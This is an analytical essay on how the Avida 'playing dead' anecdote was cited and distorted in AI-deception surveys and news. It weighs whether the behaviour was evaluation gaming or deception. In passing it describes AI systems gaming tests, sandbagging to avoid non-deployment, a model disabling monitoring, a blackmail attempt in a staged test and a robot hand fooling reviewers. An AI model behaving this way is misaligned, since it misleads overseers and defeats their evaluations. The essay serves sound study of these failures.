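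Here Lehman and colleagues must share the blame, since they titled the anecdote "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test" and wrote that the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs. They caution in their background section that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity, but that section comes well before the anecdotes, and a researcher who went straight to Ofria's two paragraphs would miss the caution.

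### The "safety test" and the slow organisms

Park and colleagues worry that an AI system might behave safely for its evaluators and dangerously after release, and they offer Ofria's experiment as a case in which an AI system has already deceived its evaluation. Ofria was trying to hold one variable constant so that he could measure another. He was not deciding whether to release the organisms, and the fast-replicating ones were not a danger to anyone. Calling his screen a safety test makes the experiment look like an exact match for Park and colleagues' concern. The story is still relevant to their argument, because a test that decides which programs survive can favour programs that do well on the test and behave differently elsewhere.

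The claim that the organisms replicated slowly during the test also makes their behaviour sound subtler than it was. According to the 2018 account, the organisms that recognised the test's fixed inputs did not replicate there at all.

The phrase doesn't fit the second round of the experiment either. After Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms skipped tasks just as often in the population as in the test, so they were no slower when he evaluated them than at other times.

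The survey's description is closest to a literal reading of Zimmer's article, in which the organisms only skipped their tasks. This is almost certainly a coincidence, since Park and colleagues cite only the journal version of the 2018 collection for the story. They may have softened "halt" to "slowly" to fit the contrast with replicating quickly.

### What the survey leaves out

The preprint's passages on the experiment omit Ofria's name, the fixed inputs, the second round and the final fix. The fixed inputs matter most, because without them a reader has to imagine that the programs somehow knew about the test. The actual explanation is that Ofria kept supplying the same numbers, and programs in Avida can react to numbers.

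Park and colleagues include this kind of explanation with another example. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from human reviewers who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball. They point out that the system was not explicitly aware of the human evaluator, and that the deception arose from the structure of the training environment. A similar sentence about Ofria's organisms would have prevented much later confusion.

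Park and colleagues use the story as a warning but leave out its ending, which would also have supported one of their survey's recommendations. Among other measures, they recommend that developers of deceptive AI systems test them regularly during deployment as well as development. Ofria's successful repair apparently relied on measuring the organisms where they lived.

### News coverage and a reader's question

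Reports on the survey introduced the story to people who had never heard of Avida. In May, Endward23 (2024), a member of an online futurology forum, quoted a sentence from the coverage. According to that sentence, AI organisms in a digital simulator "played dead" to trick a test meant to eliminate AI systems that replicate rapidly.

In some ways this sentence is better than the passages it condenses. It restores the word "organisms", places them in a digital simulator, calls the test simply a test, and says they played dead without adding that they replicated slowly. But the word "trick" still attributes a purpose to them, and the sentence identifies the experiment only as "one study", with no name, place or date.

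Endward23 understood that the survey was an overview of other people's work, noticed the gap, and asked whether anybody could say which case this was. The same reader then posted the answer, quoting the passage on Ofria's experiment from the *Patterns* version and giving the full reference to the 2020 journal version of the collection. The quoted passage matches the preprint except for the citation style and a comma, so the errors about slow replication and the experimenter's intention remain in the *Patterns* version.

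Getting from the news report to the collection had meant going first to the survey and then to its reference. The answer doesn't describe what kind of source the collection is, but it includes the full title, which contains the words "A Collection of Anecdotes", so anyone who read that far could see that "one study" was an anecdote. The survey's short citation doesn't show this, because it is only a surname and a year in the preprint and a number in the journal.

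### From survey to experiment

Founding Fuel's *When AI Cheats Its Creators*, an undated article from 2025 or later, departs much further from the source. In its version, a team at MIT observed the behaviour in May 2024 in AI agents whose task was to replicate themselves. The agents discovered that replicating too quickly triggered alerts, so they slowed down during tests and sped up afterwards.

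The date and place evidently come from the survey, which *Patterns* published in May 2024, when Park was at MIT. The writer, or an intermediate source, seems to have mistaken the people who described the experiment for the people who carried it out. Ofria worked at Michigan State University, and Zimmer had published the story more than 19 years before the survey.

The mechanism is also new. Neither of Ofria's accounts describes anything like an alert that organisms could trigger and then learn to avoid. An organism that replicated too fast in the test was removed, so it could not learn from the result. Nor did any organism wait for the testing to end. The test and the organism's life in the population were separate runs of the same genome, so a program that halted in the test had nothing to resume in the population.

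Founding Fuel correctly says that the agents had no explicit rule to deceive, a point other retellings leave vague. But the article also describes the agents pretending to be dumb to stay undetected, then writing new code and creating "fresh avatars of themselves". Its heading, "Playing Dumb to Survive", is closer to the titles in the 2018 collection and the specification gaming list than to the survey's "play dead", so the survey may not have been the writer's only source.

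The story's placement adds to the distortion. It comes between an account of OpenAI's o1 model, which according to the article tried to disable its monitoring, and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail in a staged test. The article ends by presenting all its examples as real experiments by leading AI companies and research labs. A reader would naturally picture a recent language model, but the programs in the story may have been about 50 instructions long.

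More readers are likely to meet the story through Park and colleagues' survey. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey led by researchers at Peking University, cites it when introducing deception as a critical safety concern. United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* lists it as an additional resource. Both direct readers to a survey that gets Ofria's purpose wrong, though neither cites it for his experiment in particular.

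### How far the citers are to blame

The 2018 collection is a respectable source for later writers to cite. It appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Ofria is one of its authors, and according to its abstract, the accounts are first-hand and "fact-checked". Peer reviewers could hardly have examined the organisms' genomes, but a researcher summarising dozens of examples can't be expected to check each one.

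Later writers usually report the core event correctly. Muehlhauser, the specification gaming list, Park and colleagues and the news coverage all describe programs that a test would have eliminated for replicating too fast, but that survived because they behaved differently during the test. Even Founding Fuel gets this right. Most of the mistakes are tolerable if a writer's only point is that a test can fail in this way.

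The mistakes that writers could have caught just by rereading the anecdote are harder to excuse. According to Ofria's two paragraphs in the collection, he ran the experiment, he was studying robustness, rates stayed constant at first, and the organisms halted their replication. Every phrase marked "wrong" in the table conflicts with those paragraphs.

None of the retellings from 2021 onwards mentions that no paper reports Ofria's experiment. Lehman and colleagues say in the introduction to their collection that most results of this kind have never been published, but they don't say so about Ofria's. The citation in the second sentence of his anecdote also looks like a reference for the experiment, and Muehlhauser and the specification gaming list both treat it as one.

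None of these later writers mentions Zimmer's article either. The anecdote in the collection doesn't cite it, so following the references there would not lead to it. The article is the best evidence of when the experiment took place, and the only published version of the story from near that time. Reading it would have shown Founding Fuel that the events could not date from 2024, and the other writers that Ofria had once described the organisms' behaviour in the test differently, as a failure to process numbers.

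## Whether it was evaluation gaming, and whether it was deception

If the 2018 account is accurate, Ofria's organisms halted on the fixed test inputs, replicated faster in the population, and so survived a screen that would otherwise have removed them. People who call this cheating or trickery are claiming both that the organisms gamed an evaluation and that they deceived somebody, and each claim needs its own argument.

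### Evaluation gaming

A system games an evaluation if it behaves differently under test than in use, and the difference improves the test's outcome for that system. The behaviour must change in response to a cue that marks the test.

Ofria's screen was a test, because its result determined whether a mutant entered the population. The definition does not depend on the tester's purpose, so the screen counts even though Ofria used it as an experimental control rather than a safety check.

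The cue was the test's fixed set of input numbers, which almost never came up in the population because inputs there were random. The organisms responded only to those numbers. If Ofria had supplied the same numbers to an organism in the population, it would have halted there too. A cue in this sense is any feature that is common in the test and rare elsewhere, and a system can respond to it without having any information about what the feature indicates. There is no exact threshold for how rare it has to be, but it would be odd to say that a genome had picked out the test if it halted on half of all random inputs.

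The difference in behaviour was as large as it could be, because the organisms replicated outside the test but not in it. Ofria kept every mutant that was no faster than its parent, so only faster mutants gained an advantage by halting. They survived only because they halted, and they were the ones that spread.

The organisms that halted on the fixed inputs meet all four conditions. Those that evolved after Ofria randomised the inputs do not, because they no longer had a cue and skipped tasks as often in the population as in the test. They were exploiting a flawed measure, which is much more common than evaluation gaming and does not require recognising a test.

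Lehman and colleagues give several examples involving GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by how many test cases it passes. When researchers used it on a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. When they limited the programs' processing time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In another anecdote, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for braking aircraft on a carrier deck. Some applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero, which earned a perfect score. None of these programs had to distinguish a test from ordinary use; the sorting program, for example, would return an empty list to a real user too.

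A tester can catch the empty list by looking at what the program does in the test. To catch one of Ofria's halted organisms, the tester has to compare its behaviour inside and outside the test, because the test alone would show only that it had halted.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, looks more like what Ofria's organisms did. In the 2025 Peking University survey, the term covers AI systems that conceal their capabilities during training or evaluation. The organisms' results fit this pattern, since they scored badly on a test that removed high scorers. But "deliberate" implies that a system underperforms to achieve a goal, and would perform well if that served the goal better.

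The organisms' behavior would have differed from deliberate underperformance if Ofria had reversed the screen to remove every mutant that failed to replicate in the test. A system that was deliberately underperforming and knew about the change would have started replicating in the test immediately. Ofria's organisms would have kept halting, and the screen would have removed their mutant offspring until a mutation happened to break the response.

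The lineage adapted to the test over the generations, while each organism only executed the code it had inherited.

It is still reasonable to say that an individual organism gamed the test, in the sense that a Volkswagen diesel car gamed emissions tests even though it, too, only ran its software.

### The argument for deception

Deception requires somebody or something that the behaviour misleads. The argument that Ofria's organisms were deceptive has four premises:

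1. The organisms' behaviour produced a false reading in the test.
2. The reading misled Ofria.
3. Selection favoured the behaviour because it misled him.
4. If a behaviour misleads someone, and selection favoured it because it does, it is deceptive.

### Was the reading false?

A critic could say that the reading was accurate, because the test measured how fast an organism replicated on certain inputs, and on those inputs the rate was zero. On this view, Ofria's mistake was to treat the result as a measure of what the organism would do in the population.

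By this objection, an animal that feigns death would not be deceiving either. When imitating a venomous snake fails, the western hog-nosed snake simulates death and gives off a smell of decay, according to Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*. The snake really is limp. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, note that feigned death in general involves very little discrepancy between what the predator perceives and what is in front of it. They still class it as deception, because an accurate perception of the body misleads the predator about the animal's condition. Similarly, an accurate reading from the test misled Ofria about the population.

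The philosopher Brian Skyrms has proposed a measure of misleading signals that does not depend on whether anyone has said anything false. As Artiga and Paternotte explain, the information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂(*P*(*q* given *m*) ÷ *P*(*q*))

The result is positive if the signal raises the probability of the state and negative if it lowers it. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one.

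Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of all mutants replicate faster than their parents in the population, but only 0.01% of those that score zero in Ofria's test do. A score of zero then carries log₂(0.0001 ÷ 0.01), or about −6.6 bits, of information about the state in which the mutant is faster. If the mutant is in fact faster, the score is misinformation, because it lowers the probability of the true state.

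These figures apply only while most organisms that test as dead really are dead. Once the halting lineage has taken over, nearly every mutant gives a reading of zero, whether fast or slow, so the reading carries no information about *q*. Somebody who knew this would correctly conclude only that the organism was either dead or playing dead.

Fallis and Lewis discuss the same puzzle about mimicry in *Animal deception and the content of signals*. An animal that encounters a mimic learns that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic, so it does not seem to be wrong about anything. They propose a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead. Ofria's case is simpler, at least while he was confused, because he did not know that halting had become common and still interpreted the readings as he would have at the start of the experiment.

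### Who was misled?

The second premise is harder to defend. Ofria could see that replication rates were rising in the population, but for a while he wrongly believed that the mutants that passed the screen were no faster than their parents.

More importantly, Ofria's beliefs did not determine which organisms survived, because the software kept or removed each mutant automatically. Selection favoured halting because it got fast mutants past the software, so the same organisms could have evolved even if Ofria had never looked at the results. The third premise is therefore false as it stands.

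One way to repair the argument is to say that the organisms deceived the screen. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that even bacteria send and receive signals, and suggest that we might also want to talk about deceiving simple machines. The Peking University survey explicitly allows the receiver of a deceptive signal to be an evaluation system.

The halting organisms got past Ofria's rule the way a forged pass gets past a card reader. This resembles deception, even though neither the rule nor the reader has beliefs that could be false. A card reader opens the door for a certain code because the people who have that code are normally authorised to enter, and a forgery exploits this connection. Ofria's rule kept mutants with low readings because a low reading normally goes with slow replication in the population, and the halting organisms exploited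 that connection. By contrast, another GenProg program tampered with the test itself by deleting the files that held the correct answers, after which the test gave every candidate a perfect score.

Treating the screen as the receiver is a better repair than keeping Ofria as the victim. His mistaken trust in the test did benefit the halting lineage, because he kept using the fixed inputs until he found out what was happening. But every halting organism in the population shared this benefit, however it had come to halt, and none gained an advantage over its neighbours by keeping him ignorant, so selection could not favour halting for that effect.

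### Was halting selected because it misled?

With that change, the third premise holds up well. The rule alone favoured low readings, whether or not they were misleading, but the organisms also had to compete. A mutant that was slow in both environments gave an accurate low reading and passed the screen, but then lost out to faster neighbours. The organisms that spread had a low reading in the test but replicated fast in the population, so the screen and the competition together selected for the mismatch.

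This was not true of the first organism that halted. If it was no faster than its parent, halting hid nothing, and the response could have spread only by luck. By the argument's standard, a fast descendant was deceptive and the first organism was not, even though both had exactly the same response.

Identical code can be deceptive in one organism and not in another, because functions often depend on history. A stone that happens to be shaped like an axe head is not a tool until somebody uses it as one. History also separates deception from error, which Artiga and Paternotte think any acceptable account of deception must do. The genome that Fortuna found performing different tasks on different inputs could also have misled a test, but only by accident, because no process had selected it for misleading one.

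### Is that enough for deception?

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on how we define deception. The table is based on the assumption that the organisms misled the screen by halting, and that selection favoured halting for this reason.

| Definition | What it requires | Halting organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling (Fallis and Lewis, following Skyrms) | A signal misleads a receiver, and the sender benefits | Deceptive, if halting is a signal |
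| Functional (Artiga and Paternotte) | A trait or behaviour has the function of misinforming | Deceptive |
| Park and colleagues | A system systematically causes false beliefs in others, as a means to an outcome other than truth | Doubtful |
| Traditional | Someone intentionally causes another to have a false belief | Not deceptive |

Fallis and Lewis require a benefit to the sender to exclude accidents. Selection can reinforce a misleading signal that benefits its sender, so such a signal doesn't mislead by coincidence. They also count benefits to the sender's genes, which fits this case, where the gains went to a lineage. Skyrms adds that the sender must benefit at the receiver's expense, which he judges by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth. If the screen had measured the true replication rate, the software would have removed the fast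 mutants and Ofria's experiment would have worked. The organisms therefore meet Skyrms's stricter standard too.

Some philosophers think definitions of this kind are too broad. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, argues that they cover some perfectly cooperative communication. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic deception*, requires the sender to exploit the receiver strategically. Martínez's counterexamples do not apply to the halting organisms, whose behavior ruined the experiment and was in no way cooperative. It is less clear whether the organisms were strategic, but Birch is asking whether this kind of deception exists in non-human animals, so "strategic" can hardly mean that the deceiver has to plan.

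Halting may also not be a signal. Artiga and Paternotte quote a widely used definition from biology, under which a signal works because the receiver's response has also evolved. Here the response was a rule that Ofria wrote, so it did not evolve. Artiga and Paternotte answer that deception does not need signals. For example, a cichlid fish in Lake Malawi feigns death to attract small scavengers, then attacks them. The scavengers did not evolve their response for the cichlid's benefit. Krstić (2023), in *We should move on from signalling-based analyses of biological deception*, agrees, and defends the view that something is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead.

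Some biologists use a narrower standard for deception in animal communication. According to *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, a deceptive behaviour must be part of the sender's normal repertoire, occur out of context so that the receiver is likely to misinterpret it, and produce a response that benefits the sender. A false alarm call can qualify because the same monkey also gives true ones. Ofria's organisms fail the first part because they had no honest use for halting; the accurate readings of zero came from other organisms that really were dead. A harmless insect that looks like a toxic one also fails, because it has only one appearance, yet biologists routinely call such mimicry deceptive. The organisms' behaviour was closer to mimicry than to a false alarm, so failing this standard does not show that they were honest.

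### Definitions that mention beliefs

Park and colleagues designed their definition of deception to apply whether or not AI systems literally have beliefs and goals. But it requires false beliefs in others, and the screen had no beliefs. The only candidate is Ofria, and his false belief was not how the organisms survived.

Their example of the simulated robot hand fits better, because the hand's trick worked only if human reviewers falsely believed it had grasped the ball. In Ofria's experiment, the software would have kept the halting organisms no matter what he believed.

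Park and colleagues also suggest asking whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. They surely would if a worker collapsed whenever a manager came to remove the fastest workers, and then went back to working fast. But they would call the worker deceptive because they assume that the worker understands the situation, and the organisms had no such understanding.

In an appendix, Park and colleagues argue that some AI systems may really have beliefs and desires, because attributing these states to them helps to explain and predict what they do. That argument does not extend to a short program in Avida. Its instructions already explain everything it does, and attributing a desire to survive to it would lead to bad predictions. For example, we would expect the program to stop halting if Ofria reversed the screen.

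The Peking University survey defines deception almost entirely by its causal effects and sets aside intention, but one of its formal conditions is that the receiver's belief must differ from the sender's. The halting organisms have no beliefs, so they don't meet the formal definition. They do fit the survey's three observable signs of strategic behaviour: a signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs reliably, and it affects what the receiver does in a way that experimenters can measure by intervening. Ofria made a rough intervention of this kind when he randomised the inputs.

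Under the traditional definition, the organisms' behavior was clearly not deception. A deceiver must intend someone to believe something false, which requires some idea of what that person believes. The organisms stored numbers in a few registers and stacks, and neither of Ofria's accounts suggests that any of those numbers represented Ofria, the screen or the organism's own replication rate.

Some kinds of deception fall between mimicry and a planned lie. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* contrasts agents that learn to deceive by trial and error with agents that target the way others draw inferences. Even the first, simpler kind learns from its own experience, which Ofria's organisms did not do.

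A defender of the traditional definition can accept that it excludes mimicry and say that biologists use "deception" as a metaphor. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a definition should cover what scientists and ordinary speakers call deception unless there is a good reason to exclude it. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species, lure its males and eat them. Artiga and Paternotte consider this a clear case of deception by an animal that surely has no intentions about anyone's beliefs. They add that it may be hard to tell whether a monkey's deception is intentional, which makes a sharp boundary difficult to apply.

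The traditional definition is still useful in a way the functional one is not, because whether we should blame or distrust someone often depends on what they intended. For Ofria's organisms, the choice of definition only affects whether we call the behaviour deception. People using either definition can agree that selection favoured a behaviour that produced misleading test results, and that no organism meant to mislead anyone.

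### What a tester needs to know

A functional sense of deception may be enough for safety testing. A tester needs to know whether a good result predicts good behaviour outside the test, and a misleading result is just as dangerous if the system being tested didn't intend to mislead.

The functional sense is also more informative to a tester than the word "error". Random errors affect good and bad systems alike, and tend to average out over repeated tests. Errors that selection has favoured are concentrated in the systems the test should catch, and repeating the test may not reveal them. Ofria could have run each halting mutant a thousand times on the fixed inputs and got zero every time. He needed to change the inputs or measure the organisms somewhere else.

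Knowing that a system is deceptive in the functional sense is enough to distrust its results, but to predict which change to the test will last, a tester also needs to know how the system recognises the test. Randomising the inputs defeated the halting response because the organisms had no other way to distinguish the test. A system that understood what a test was could look for other signs of one, including signs that had never appeared in an earlier test.

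### The warning about over-attribution

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, warns against reading too much into behaviour of this kind. It criticises research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that their developers do not want, and compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and such anecdotes convinced many researchers that apes could form sentences. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

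Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires without justification. They are criticising studies of language models, but Ofria's story has at least three of the same weaknesses. It is an anecdote, he reports no control populations, and in Zimmer's version the organisms "tricked" Ofria.

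They also mention Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof. Its trainer unknowingly cued it to stop by breathing out. This is a close parallel to Ofria's experiment, because in both cases a cue that the human had not noticed explains behaviour that looks like understanding. Hans did stop at the right number, and the organisms did halt in the test, but once the cue is known, there is no reason to think that the horse could add or that the organisms knew about the test.

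One defense of anecdotes is that a single case can prove something is possible. Summerfield and colleagues respond with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call does not show whether the player cheated or made a mistake; only a repeated pattern can. This objection applies less to Ofria's story than to most anecdotes, because a response to the test can spread through a population only by getting many mutants past the screen over many generations. Even a single run therefore contains a repeated pattern, but it cannot show how often other populations would evolve the same response.

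"Playing dead" is the ordinary name for something beetles do, and it doesn't imply a plan. Ofria went further when he told Zimmer what the organisms "said", but he was obviously joking. Such phrases are misleading when taken literally, as they were in some later retellings.

Summerfield and colleagues propose that a deceiver must mislead another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. The halting organisms fail this condition because they did not represent their replication rates. The condition makes sense for a language model that gives a false answer, because it separates a lie from an honest mistake. But it would also exclude the fireflies. For an evolved behaviour, the history of selection can separate deception from accident even if the organism has no private representation of the truth.

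### Comparison with language models

Some language models say that they may be in a test, which no organism in Avida could do. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues showed models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered correctly more often than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated.

Summerfield and colleagues think this conclusion confuses classifying a transcript with knowing one's own situation. A program can classify photographs as indoor or outdoor without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. Ofria's organisms, by contrast, could not have classified anything as a test, but they behaved differently when they were in one.

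An experiment by Meinke and colleagues (2025), also described by Summerfield and colleagues, is closer to Ofria's because it used a test that penalised high scores. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

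The model read the rule in plain language and changed its answers within a single run, whereas Ofria's organisms in Avida needed many generations of mutation and selection. If the researchers had reversed the rule in their instructions, the model could presumably have started answering correctly straight away. Deliberate underperformance requires this flexibility, which the organisms lacked.

It is less clear whose goal the model was serving. The researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason to underperform. Summerfield and colleagues argue that experiments of this kind often cannot distinguish scheming from following instructions. They also doubt that a model's written reasoning reliably shows what produced its answer.

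The evidence differs too. Meinke and colleagues compared the model's scores with and without the rule, and other researchers can repeat the comparison. Ofria published no measurements or genomes. But if one of his genomes turned up, it could establish the mechanism more firmly than a language model's reasoning does. A researcher could follow the short program instruction by instruction on the test inputs and find where it stopped copying itself.
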